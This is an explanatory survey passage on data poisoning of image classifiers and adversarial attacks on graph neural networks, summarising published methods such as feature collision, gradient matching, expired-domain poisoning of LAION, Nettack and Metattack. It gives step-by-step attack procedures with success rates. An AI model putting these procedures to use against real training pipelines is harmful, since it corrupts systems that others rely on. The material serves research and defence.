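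Retraining may stop an evasion attack, because the new model may correctly classify an input that fooled the old one, although attacks often transfer between models. Poison survives any retraining that uses the same contaminated data, but it has no effect until the model is trained on it. In the scenario Nelson and colleagues describe, an organisation retrains its filter periodically, perhaps once a week, so the attacker has to send the poison before the next retraining and then wait. An attacker trying to evade the filter can see within minutes whether a message got through, and try again if it didn't.

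The poisoning attacker also has to predict more. An evasion attacker has the photograph that the model will classify, but a victim-specific poisoning attacker has to prepare for an input that may not exist yet, such as a competitor's unwritten bid. Cinà and colleagues found that some poisoning attacks work only if the attacker has the exact test input in advance, an assumption that earlier papers had not stated. An attack tuned to one photograph of a stop sign may fail on another photograph of the same sign taken in different light.

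## Poisoning image classifiers: one image, one group or every image

A poisoning attacker who wants an error on one known photograph doesn't need to change the rest of the model's behaviour. Causing errors on a group of photographs, or on all of them, usually requires control of more of the training data. In published attacks on deep networks, the share of training data controlled by the attacker has ranged from well under 0.1% for an error on a single photograph to 100% for errors across all photographs.

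### One image, with correctly labelled poison

The crude way to get one photograph misclassified is to add it to the training data with the wrong label, which a large network will memorise. This fails if somebody checks the labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) shows how to do it without a wrong label. The attacker puts an altered picture online, a program collects it for training, and a person labels it correctly. In the title, "targeted" means that the attacker chooses the victim photograph, but the attack is also targeted in the sense used here, because it succeeds only if the model gives that photograph a class chosen in advance.

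Their method, feature collision, relies on the fact that the last layer of a network doesn't work on pixels. It works on a list of numbers, called features, that the earlier layers compute from the pixels. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can have nearly the same features. To get a photograph v of a fish labelled "dog", the attacker does the following:

1. Take a photograph b of a dog.
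2. Search for an image p that minimises ‖f(p) − f(v)‖² + β‖p − b‖², where f computes the features. The first term pulls the features of p towards those of the fish. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the dog, and β sets the balance.
3. Leave p where the victim will collect it. Anyone who looks at it will label it "dog".

Before retraining, the model would classify p as a fish, because its features lie among those of fish. Because p is labeled "dog", training has to correct this. If only the last layer is trainable, the features stay fixed and only the boundary between the classes can move. The boundary rotates until p is on the dog side, and v usually ends up there too because its features are almost the same. Training doesn't correct the error on v, because v isn't in the training data.

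Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of Inception v3 to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each and a single poisoned image, or 0.06% of the training data. They repeated this with 1,099 victim photographs, and the attack worked every time. Accuracy on other photographs fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The set-up favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so it could fit all of them, including the poison. With two classes, there was also only one possible wrong label, but adding a third class, cats, left the success rate at 100%.

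A single poisoned image failed when all the layers were trainable, because the network could fit the label by changing its earlier layers so that the features of p moved away from those of v and back among those of p's own class. Shafahi and colleagues overcame this with 50 poisoned images made from different photographs, each blended with a copy of the victim photograph at 30% opacity. On CIFAR-10, 50 images are 0.1% of the training set. The attack made the network label a bird "dog" about 60% of the time, and any other wrong label counted as a failure.

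### Matching the gradient

Feature collision works badly when the victim trains a network from scratch, because the attacker can't know what features the network will learn. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, which is more predictable. Training follows this gradient, so the attacker alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient from a mislabelled copy of the victim photograph.

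The four-pixel classifier from earlier shows how correctly labelled data can do this. It gives the cat image (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4) a lead of 0.5 for "cat". Suppose the attacker also has an ambulance image, (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8), which the model classifies correctly. For any image labelled "ambulance", the gradient is the image's pixels multiplied by the probability the model gives to "cat". The gradients for the ambulance image and the cat image mislabelled "ambulance" have a cosine similarity of 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction.

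The attacker now shifts each pixel of the ambulance by 0.1, giving (0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7). The model still classifies it as an ambulance, but the cosine rises to 0.83. Three learning steps of size 1 on the original ambulance reduce the lead of "cat" on the cat image to 0.13, while three on the altered ambulance put "ambulance" ahead by 0.05. In real training, genuine photographs of cats counteract this effect, so one altered image is rarely enough.

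For a deep network, the attack works like this:

1. Take a surrogate network already trained on clean data.
2. Pick some training images from the class that the victim photograph should receive.
3. Compute the gradient for the victim photograph with that wrong label, and the summed gradient for the chosen images with their correct labels.
4. Change the pixels of the chosen images, within the perturbation budget, to raise the cosine between the two gradients.
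5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds from each of eight random starts, and keep the best result.

In the last layer, the gradients can align only if the features do, so this part of the attack resembles feature collision, but gradient matching also covers the earlier layers. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the learning steps are small enough, the victim's ordinary training lowers the attacker's loss at every step. The attacker aligns the gradients for only one set of parameters, so the proof doesn't guarantee success. In their experiments, however, the alignment stayed positive throughout the victim's training on poisoned data, while it was negative with clean data.

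Altering 0.05% of the ImageNet training photographs (more than 500) by at most 8/255 made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the victim photograph the chosen label 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered by up to 16/255, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and feature collision 1.25%. As a harder test, Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models its users can't inspect. The chosen label was among the model's top five answers in all five runs, but came first in only one.

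### The same attacks under common conditions

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, objected that success rates like these depended on convenient and sometimes unrealistic set-ups. Researchers had used different networks and budgets, and often few trials. The feature-collision tests mostly turned aeroplanes into frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues reran several attacks 100 times each with randomly chosen images and classes, then changed one condition at a time. These are their results for feature collision on CIFAR-10:

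| Conditions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original set-up, with 50 poisoned images | 92% |
| The victim trains with random crops and mirror images, as is standard | 51% |
| The victim photograph is mirrored | 7% |
| Common benchmark: a network trained from scratch, 500 poisoned images, changes of at most 8/255 | 1.33% |

The first figure is higher than the 60% that Shafahi and colleagues had reported, so the reruns were not biased against the method. The 7% matters most for an attack in the physical world, where a new angle or different light changes an image more than mirroring does.

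Gradient matching did better, succeeding 26% of the time in the same benchmark. Geiping and colleagues reported 41% there when they prepared the poison on six surrogates of three designs. Random crops cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%, but the rate recovered to 91% when the attacker also applied random crops while preparing the poison. The benchmark therefore shows that feature collision hardly works against networks trained from scratch, a case that Shafahi and colleagues had not tested. Single-image poisoning remains a real threat, though, because a one-in-four chance of causing a chosen error could be worthwhile to an attacker.

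Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed that the usual measure of an attack's budget, the share of training data poisoned, is a poor basis for comparison. When they kept that share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, success rates changed with no consistent trend. An attack that needs to poison 0.1% of CIFAR-10 may need quite a different share of a larger dataset.

### A group of images

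An attacker may want errors on a type of input, such as photographs of one kind of car, including some that nobody has taken yet. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, placed this goal between causing errors on one image and causing them on every image. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes it from single-image poisoning because the attacker targets a distribution of inputs instead of a known list.

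Extending a single-image attack to many images is hard. Jagielski and colleagues used gradient matching to poison 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, targeting 30 photographs at once. The attack caused errors on only 7% of the photographs when the 30 were picked at random from one class, and on 13% when they resembled one another.

Their own attack uses similarity from the start, and a simpler kind of poison:

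1. Train a surrogate on data similar to the victim's.
2. Run images through it and sort them by their last-layer features into 100 clusters.
3. Choose a cluster.
4. Take images from that cluster, give them all the same wrong label, and add them to the victim's training data.

The cluster lies apart from other images, so the network can learn the wrong label for it without changing its other predictions much. If the data come with descriptions, such as age or car colour, the attacker can use those to define the group instead. Unlike feature collision, this attack requires control of the labels.

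Jagielski and colleagues added 126 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 training set of 25,000 and raised the error rate on one group by 74 percentage points, measured on test images the attacker did not have. Across the five most vulnerable groups, the error rate rose by an average of 62 points, while accuracy on everything else fell by about 1.3 points. These are the worst groups out of 100, so the figures apply to an attacker who can choose the easiest group. They also depend on the attacker knowing the network's design. When a different type of network was used to form the groups, the increase for the worst groups was about 16 points.

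*Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested whether stronger attacks would even out the differences in how easily groups can be poisoned. On a standard set of census records, some groups remained much easier to poison than others. An attacker targeting a particular group may therefore find it hard to poison.

Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defence for two-class models whose predictions for each group depend mainly on that group's training examples. If n training examples fall into k groups, some group has at most n/k members, and about that many mislabelled examples can outweigh them. With 25,000 examples in 100 groups, about 250 mislabelled examples would be enough. Real networks only partly fit this description, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even with twice as many poisoned examples as clean ones.

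The attack is non-targeted under its definition, because any error on the group counts. In practice, it gives every poisoned example the same wrong label, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible. An attacker who wants a particular error can choose the label directly, and Jagielski and colleagues note that their definition adapts easily to that goal.

### Every image, from part of the training data

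Label flipping is the oldest method for causing general damage. The attacker changes the labels of some training examples but not the examples themselves. The effect depends on which labels they change. In the earlier classifier with class 0 at 0, 1 and 2 and class 1 at 7, 8 and 9, relabelling the 7 moves the threshold from 4.5 to 5.5, while relabelling the 9 moves it only to 5.25. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips can be far from the best choice, but finding the best set is computationally intractable, so attackers use approximations.

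In back-gradient poisoning, introduced by Muñoz-González and colleagues, the attacker improves the poisoned examples themselves by working backwards through training. The method extended gradient-based poisoning from a few simple kinds of model to neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues were also the first to study whether poison prepared for one learning algorithm harms another. But the method follows only a short stretch of training. Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that it is ineffective against deep networks, as Muñoz-González and colleagues had acknowledged.

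Engstrom and colleagues improved on this in 2025, using exact gradients through a full training run to lower a deep network's accuracy by 14 points. Researchers had already caused a much larger drop in 2021 by altering every training image.

### Making a whole dataset useless

Someone who controls the entire training set can alter every photograph slightly, keep all the labels correct, and still make the set nearly worthless for training. Fowl and colleagues suggest that a social media company could use this defensively, altering its users' photographs before publishing them so that anyone who copies them without permission can't train a useful model on them.

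One way to do this is to make the photographs too easy, as in "unlearnable examples", a method from early 2021. Its alterations lower the loss on each image, so the image has little influence on training. Fowl and colleagues did the opposite, using ordinary evasion attacks. They trained a network on clean data, kept its parameters fixed, and altered every training photograph with 250 steps of projected gradient descent so that this network misclassified it. Then they trained a new network on the altered photographs with their original labels. This avoids the bilevel problem, because the attacker doesn't have to work out how the alterations will affect training.

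On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 trained on these altered photographs classified only about 6% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy was 20% with unlearnable examples and 91% with random noise of the same size. Guessing would give 10%, so the network had learned something systematically wrong. It fit its training data, classifying 99.99% of the altered photographs correctly, but classified only 6% of the same photographs correctly without the alterations.

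Fowl and colleagues attribute this to the features that the evasion attack adds. To make the first network classify a dog as a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that networks use to recognise cats. When the new network trains on this picture with the label "dog", it learns to associate cat patterns with that label, so it classifies clean pictures of cats as dogs.

To test the explanation, the researchers relabelled each altered photograph with the class the first network had assigned to it. The dog with cat patterns, for example, was now labelled "cat". A network trained on the photographs with these labels, which look wrong to a person, classified 76% of clean test images correctly. The patterns must therefore contain real information about the classes.

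### Why a chosen class did more damage

Fowl and colleagues made the alterations in two ways. In the non-targeted version, each photograph could move towards any wrong class. In the targeted version, they assigned every class a different wrong class and pushed all its photographs towards that one. The table gives the accuracy of a new ResNet-18 on clean test images:

| Training photographs | CIFAR-10, 4/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet, 8/255 |
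|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | 95% | 67% | 67% |
| Altered towards any wrong class | 40% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| Altered towards a chosen wrong class | 24% | 7% | 4% | 1% |

On ImageNet, the targeted version was far more destructive at both budgets. On CIFAR-10, it had a clear advantage only at the smaller one.

The likely reason is that a targeted attack puts each class's patterns throughout the photographs of exactly one other class, where they predict the label well. Non-targeted attacks move each photograph towards the nearest wrong class, and Fowl and colleagues found that the photographs tend to end up in a small number of classes. Suppose photographs of wolves, foxes and cats all move towards "husky". Husky patterns then appear under three wrong labels, so they don't help predict any of them, and the new network can ignore them. No other photographs have acquired fox patterns,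 so the network is less likely to connect those with a wrong label.

Fowl and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, many of which a non-targeted attack never reaches. The CIFAR-10 results fit the hypothesis, since the alterations are less likely to miss some classes when there are only ten.

This is consistent with the earlier result that forcing a chosen error is never easier than forcing any error, because that result compares two goals for the same attack on the same model. Here, the attacker aims for a chosen class only in the evasion attack on the first network. Success in the poisoning attack on the second network is non-targeted, because any wrong answer lowers accuracy. Choosing classes makes the first attack harder, but the resulting poison lowers the second network's accuracy more.

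The poisoning can also be targeted. Fowl and colleagues found that the new network confused the same pairs of classes as the first one, but in reverse. Altering photographs of dogs with an evasion attack aimed at "cat" made the new network label clean cats "dog".

### How much data an attacker can control

Cinà and colleagues object that attacks which alter most of a training set assume the attacker has too much control over the data. Training data often come from many people, so few attackers could change most of them. In *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) say one such method is limited to hypothetical situations in which the attacker controls the entire training set. In their survey, they conclude that it was still unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously harm deep networks in practice.

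The results of Fowl and colleagues support the objection. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 photographs were left unaltered, accuracy rose from 6% to 85%. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 82%, so the altered photographs were no longer harmful and even helped slightly. On ImageNet, accuracy was likewise 48% with the altered photographs and 45% without them. Altering 90% of a dataset in this way is therefore a poor attack, though it does keep the value of the altered photographs from anyone who copies them.

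The objection is weaker when the attacker alters every image in one class. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect. Recognition of those people fell from 86% to 8%. A company or a careful individual might control all the training photographs of one face, even if they control almost none of the dataset.

For single-image attacks, the amount of data is a much smaller obstacle. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines how an attacker could poison a collection of hundreds of millions of pictures. Such collections are usually published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose owners have stopped paying for them, so anyone can buy such a domain and serve a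 different picture to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough expired domains to control at least 0.01%, or roughly 40,000, of the about 408 million captioned pictures in LAION-400M. Carlini and colleagues bought some of these domains to watch the traffic, without serving any poisoned pictures, and counted at least ten downloads of the collection a month. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because its makers had taken nearly a year to gather it and some domains had expired by then.

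The attacker can't change the captions, but this is a weak restriction because they can buy domains whose pictures already have captions naming the class they want, and replace those pictures. Nobody checks hundreds of millions of pictures by hand, so the replacements don't have to match their captions as closely as Shafahi and colleagues' poison matched its labels.

Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, using only pictures on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the collection, made a newly trained model give a particular image the chosen label 60% of the time. That figure is rough because they trained only one model and tried ten classes. In a second test, the same number of replacements made a safety filter classify a particular harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The poisoned share was 200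 times smaller than the 0.05% that Geiping and colleagues needed on ImageNet, partly because this attacker could replace whole pictures instead of altering them by a few brightness levels.

A budget of $1,000 gave control of less than 1% of each dataset that Carlini and colleagues examined. That is too little to cause general damage, because the whole-dataset attack stops working when a tenth of the data stays clean.

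Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already used expired domains in this way, by searching two collections for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. The only match in either was a domain whose new owner had replaced every picture with an advertisement. Cinà and colleagues describe a real but cruder case of image poisoning, in which extremists tried to corrupt Google's image search by submitting photographs of ovens on wheels labelled "Jewish baby strollers". The attack required no gradients and no knowledge of the model.

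## Attacks on graph models: a chosen node or the whole graph

In a citation graph, a citation between two papers either exists or doesn't, so the smallest possible change to the links is adding or removing one citation. A graph neural network mixes each paper's features with those of its neighbours, so that change affects the predictions for both papers and for others near them. By contrast, an attacker can change each pixel of a photograph by a tiny amount, and in an evasion attack the model's predictions for other photographs don't change.

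The search for an attack is harder because a link is either present or absent. Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers, has about 3.9 million pairs of papers whose link an attacker could add or remove, and about 8 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five of those pairs. An attacker can treat links as fractional and follow the gradient, but the gradient only describes the effect of a very small change to a link. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) compared gradients with the effects of changing whole links and found that they often differed, sometimes even in sign.

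### Five papers and one false citation

Suppose five papers have these features, which measure how much of each text concerns each of three subjects:

| Paper | Theory | Neural networks | Genetic algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The only citation links papers 1 and 2. A simple model averages each paper's features with those of its neighbours and picks the subject with the highest average. The attacker wants an error on paper 1 and may add or remove one link:

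| Change | Average for paper 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | Theory |
| Remove the link to 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Theory |
| Add a link to 3 | 0.37, 0.53, 0.10 | Neural networks |
| Add a link to 4 | 0.37, 0.20, 0.43 | Genetic algorithms |
| Add a link to 5 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Theory |

A non-targeted attacker can link paper 1 to either paper 3 or paper 4, and would probably choose paper 3 because it gives the wrong label a lead of 0.17 instead of 0.07. A targeted attacker who wants paper 1 labeled "genetic algorithms" has to link it to paper 4.

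Most graph networks mix features twice, and here a second round of averaging makes it harder to cause a chosen error. Adding the link to paper 3 still changes the label, with averages of 0.41, 0.49 and 0.10. Adding the link to paper 4 now gives 0.41, 0.22 and 0.38, so the label stays "theory". No single change to the links produces "genetic algorithms" any more, but adding the link to paper 4 and also removing the one to paper 2 does.

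The second round also lets the attacker affect paper 1 without editing it directly. If they link paper 3 to paper 2, the averages for paper 1 become 0.46, 0.42 and 0.13. Theory's lead falls from 0.25 to 0.04, which is nearly enough to cause an error.

### What counts as unnoticeable

The budget for a graph attack usually caps the number of changes, but Zügner and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to keep an attack hidden, so they add two tests.

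The first concerns degrees, meaning how many links each node has. In many real networks, the share of nodes with x links is roughly proportional to x^(−α), so most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. The test fits such a curve to the original graph and another to the altered graph, then fits a single curve to both together. It computes

Λ = 2 × (log-likelihood with two curves − log-likelihood with one curve)

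and rejects any change that raises Λ to about 0.004 or more. This is very strict, since two samples drawn from the same curve would fail 95% of the time.

The second test concerns features, which in a citation network are words. Removing a word is always allowed. Adding word i to a paper with the set of words S is allowed only if

(1/|S|) × Σ Eᵢⱼ/dⱼ, summed over the words j in S,

exceeds half its largest possible value. Eᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j already occur together in some paper and 0 otherwise, and dⱼ is the number of different words that occur with j. Suppose a paper contains one specialised word, which occurs with 10 others, and one common word, which occurs with 1,000. The largest possible value is 0.0505, so the threshold is about 0.025. A new word that has occurred only with the specialised word scores 0.05 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the common word scores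 0.0005 and fails. Without this test, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

Changes that pass these tests would fool someone who checks the graph's statistics, but an author who rereads their own reference list is more likely to notice a citation they never made.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*, instead require that an attack leave the correct answer unchanged. They could enforce this exactly on artificial graphs, where the model's task was to count the separate pieces. An added link that joins two pieces changes the correct count, so that attack is invalid. A paper's correct subject can't be computed in this way, so on citation networks they only allowed the attacker to delete one link within two steps of the victim.

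### Nettack

Nettack, the attack by Zügner and colleagues, targets one node. The attacker controls a set of nodes and can change only their features and links. In a direct attack, that set contains only the target node. In an influencer attack, it consists of other nodes, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change how the model labels another account they can't access.

The objective is to maximise

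[max over c ≠ y of ln Z_c] − ln Z_y,

where y is the victim's original class and Z_c is the probability that the model gives to class c after training on the altered graph. Retraining the model for each of millions of candidate changes would take far too long, so Nettack uses a simpler surrogate. It is a two-layer graph convolutional network without the step that sets negative values to zero. The two layers then collapse into one product, Â²XW. X holds the features, W the trained parameters, and Â the link weights 1/√(dᵢdⱼ), squared because the network mixes twice. The softmax can go too, because its divisor is the same for every class and cancels in the difference.

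The attack then works like this:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and keep W fixed.
2. List the links and words that the attacker may change without failing either test.
3. For each link, compute the victim's new logits exactly. This takes little work, because the victim's logits depend only on nodes within two steps and a formula updates each affected entry of Â² directly.
4. For each word i in a paper u, compute the gain from changing it. Adding the word changes the margin by [Â²]ᵥᵤ(W_ic − W_iy), where v is the victim and c is the wrong class that currently has the highest logit. Removing it reverses the sign.
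5. Make the single change that gives the best score, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

This is a greedy search, so it can miss a pair of changes that work well only together.

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, on Citeseer (2,110 papers and 3,757 links) and on PolBlogs (1,222 political blogs and 16,714 links). In each of five random splits they picked 40 victims that the surrogate had classified correctly: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. The budget was the victim's number of links plus two. In the influencer attack, the attacker controlled five random neighbours of the victim. These are the shares of victims that a graph convolutional network misclassified after training on the altered graph:

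| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% | 7% |
| Random links to nodes of other classes | 39% | 40% | 64% |
| One-step gradient method | 97% | 93% | 59% |
| Nettack, direct | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| Nettack, influencer | 33% | 38% | 14% |

On all three graphs, random links attached to the victim did more damage than the influencer attack's carefully chosen changes to its neighbours. An influencer attacker also had to see about 75% of the graph to succeed, while a direct attacker who saw only 10% could still do significant damage.

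The 99% figure comes from attacks with a generous budget. For a paper with three citations, the attacker can make five changes, enough to remove all three links and add two false ones. On the surrogate model, about three changes were enough on average to cause an error.

Zügner and Günnemann later described Nettack as targeted because it aims at a single node. In the terms used here, it is victim-specific but non-targeted. Because the objective contains "max over c ≠ y", the attack raises whichever wrong class is easiest to raise, and the class c in step 4 can change between rounds. In the five-paper example, with the averages as scores, the attack picks the link to paper 3 even if the attacker would have preferred "genetic algorithms". To force a chosen class, the attacker would have to replace this objective with the targeted margin used on photographs.

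### Which false links do the most harm

Nettack tries every permitted link. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, looked for a way to tell in advance which links are worth trying. They estimate the "noise" that a new link between victim u and node v would bring in as

D(u, v) / √((dᵤ + 1)(dᵥ + 1)),

where D measures how differently a surrogate classifies the two nodes, and d again counts a node's links including the one to itself. The denominator comes from the network's own weights. Suppose the victim has two neighbours. A new neighbour with no other links gets a weight of 1/√8, or 0.35, while one with 15 other links gets 1/√68, or 0.12. Obscure papers therefore make the best false neighbours. On Cora, the papers that the attacks selected had fewer than two links on average, compared with about four for the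 whole graph.

Adding the noisiest links without any further calculation fooled a graph convolutional network on 75% of the victims in Cora. The best version of the attack, which tries combinations of the noisiest links, reached 97%, compared with 90% for Nettack when it could change only links. The number of changes allowed was equal to the victim's number of links. On PubMed, which has 19,717 papers, the attack took about seven seconds per victim, while Nettack took about 31. Nettack did better against a network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, fooling it on 74% of the victims in Cora, compared with 66% for the other attack.

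The new neighbours also show how a non-targeted attacker uses its freedom to cause any error. On Cora, about 31% of them belonged to the victim's second most likely class, none to its own class, and the rest to the other five. An earlier attack, SGA, links victims only to nodes of the second most likely class. It succeeded on 85% of the victims in Cora and 67% in Citeseer, against 97% and 95% for Fang and colleagues' best attack. The two attacks differ in other ways, but aiming for the second most likely class is evidently not always the easiest way to cause an error.

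### Learning to attack from labels alone

Nettack needs the graph's data to train a surrogate. Dai, Li and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to attack a model that returns only labels. The program picks one end of a link and then the other, so on Cora it compares about 5,400 options per change instead of millions. The reward is 1 if the victim's final label is any wrong label and −1 if it is the right one. The researchers call the attack non-targeted, but Jin and colleagues list the single-node version as targeted because it has a chosen victim.

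The program lowered the accuracy of a graph convolutional network on Cora from 81.0% to 71.2% by deleting one link per victim. The best possible attack, found by trying every permitted deletion, would have lowered it to 70.7%. The program could also attack new victims without querying the model about them, which lowered accuracy on those from 80.2% to 75.0%.

### Metattack and the whole graph

In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) introduce Metattack, which aims to lower accuracy over all the unlabelled nodes at once. It treats the table of links as a setting of the training procedure, like the learning rate, and computes how the loss after training depends on it. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used the same approach for poisoned images.

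The attacker can't measure the loss on the unlabelled nodes directly, because their labels are unknown. Metattack therefore guesses them:

1. Train a surrogate on the known labels and record its predictions for all the other nodes.
2. Train the surrogate again from a random start for 100 steps, keeping track of how the parameters at each step depend on every possible link.
3. Compute the slope g of the final loss on the guessed labels with respect to each link.
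4. Score each pair of nodes as g × (1 − 2a), where a is 1 if they are linked and 0 if not. A high score means that switching the link on or off should raise the loss.
5. Switch the link with the highest score, unless that would cut a node off or visibly alter the distribution of degrees. Return to step 2.

Zügner and Günnemann let the attacker change 5% of the links. These are the error rates of a graph convolutional network trained on the altered graph:

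| Graph | Links changed | No attack | Random changes | Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 399 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Citeseer | 188 | 28.5% | 28.9% | 34.6% |
| PolBlogs | 836 | 6.4% | 11.2% | 22.5% |

The random changes only removed links within a class and added links between classes, using the true labels of all nodes. Metattack did much more damage with less information. Giving it the true labels instead of guesses hardly helped, and on Cora-ML it lowered the error rate to 21.0%.

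These rates are lower than Nettack's 99%, but the attacks' budgets differ greatly. On Cora-ML, Metattack made one change for every seven papers and caused about 200 additional errors, or one error for every two changes. It can also skip papers that are harder to attack, while Nettack has to target the paper the attacker chose. On Citeseer, the altered links made the network less accurate than a simple classifier that used only the papers' words, so ignoring the links would have worked better.

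The changed links do most of their harm during training, through the parameters the network learns. In a test with 25% of the links changed, a network trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A network trained on the altered graph was only about 52% accurate, even on the clean graph. Zügner and Günnemann could not fully explain why the changes worked so well. About 71% of them added a link between papers of different classes, but the random changes followed the same pattern and did little harm.

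Metattack is indiscriminate and non-targeted because any wrong label on any unlabelled node raises the loss. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (2025) extends the method to models that predict missing links.

### Graphs with millions of nodes

Most earlier attacks store a number for every pair of nodes, which would take 24 terabytes for Products, a shopping network of 2.4 million items. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this by working on a random sample of pairs, repeatedly keeping the promising ones and replacing the rest. This let them attack single nodes in a graph of 111 million papers and the whole Products graph, in both cases with the model's parameters fixed.

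Geisler and colleagues also found that cross-entropy works well for attacking one node but poorly when thousands of nodes share one budget. Its slope with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The slope is therefore 0.99 for a node that the model already gets wrong with p = 0.01, but only 0.45 for one that it barely gets right with p = 0.55. As a result, the attack uses its changes on nodes that are already wrong, and the loss rises while accuracy stays the same. They replaced cross-entropy with tanh(highest wrong logit − correct logit), which is steepest where the two logits are equal. This loss is also non-targeted, because it accepts any wrong class.

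Changing about 2% of the links in the Products graph pushed accuracy below 60%, roughly what a neural network achieves there without using links. Large graphs were also vulnerable to attacks on single nodes. When the number of link changes was limited to a quarter of the victim node's link count, the attack succeeded on 38% of victims in Cora-ML and 92% in a graph of 169,000 papers.

### Forcing a chosen class

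Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020), in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, describe an attack that is targeted in the sense used here. The attacker prepares it once and can then use it on any victim:

1. Pick three nodes that belong to the chosen class, and link two fake nodes with no features to each.
2. Take 20 sample nodes from other classes and calculate what would happen if each had links to the three chosen nodes.
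3. Find the feature of a fake node that would do most to raise the probability of the chosen class over that of each sample's current class, and switch it on. Do this 25 times.
4. Link the victim to the three chosen nodes.

The victim then receives the features of the fake nodes from two steps away. The network itself stays unchanged. The success rate averaged 83% over all the classes of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, but it varied widely by class, from 55% to 95% in Cora and from 58% to nearly 100% in Citeseer. With one chosen node instead of three, the success rate for the hardest class in Cora was only 12.5%.

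Dai, Zhu and Luo define success as misclassification, which taken literally would include any wrong label. Their count seems to have been narrower, because the 12.5% is below the 19% of Cora papers that the network used by Dai, Li and colleagues got wrong before any attack. Dai, Zhu and Luo may have counted only nodes given the chosen label, or only nodes that their network had classified correctly beforehand. The 83% is therefore an upper limit on how often the attack produced the chosen class.

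*Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations* (2021) reports separate rates for the two goals. The researchers added as many links to each victim as it already had, and kept the model fixed:

| Attack and measure of success | Citeseer | Cora | ACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, any wrong label | 87% | 91% | 68% |
| Gradient method aimed at a chosen label, that label | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
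| Random links, the chosen label | 54% | 63% | 64% |

Causing a chosen error appears to be easier than causing any error at all, which can't be true of the best possible attacks. This is partly due to how the researchers chose the target labels. They first ran the non-targeted gradient method and used the wrong label it produced, so they already knew that each target label could be produced. Random labels would have been a harder test. The non-targeted search was also weak, because running the targeted search instead would have caused more errors.

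The random links presumably joined the victim only to nodes of the chosen class, which is one of the ways the researchers adapted existing attacks to this goal. On Cora, they made the model misclassify 63.0% of the victims and assign 62.6% of the victims to the chosen class, so nearly every error was the intended one. Unlike an attacker on a photograph, an attacker on a graph doesn't have to construct the features of the chosen class and only has to link the victim to existing nodes that have them.

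### Adding nodes instead of changing them

Linking to existing nodes still requires access to the victim's links, and few attackers can edit somebody else's list of references or friends. Creating new accounts is much easier, so Sun and colleagues argued in 2020 that injecting forged nodes is more realistic than changing existing links, according to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024). Their attack also used reinforcement learning and worked better on graphs with few links.

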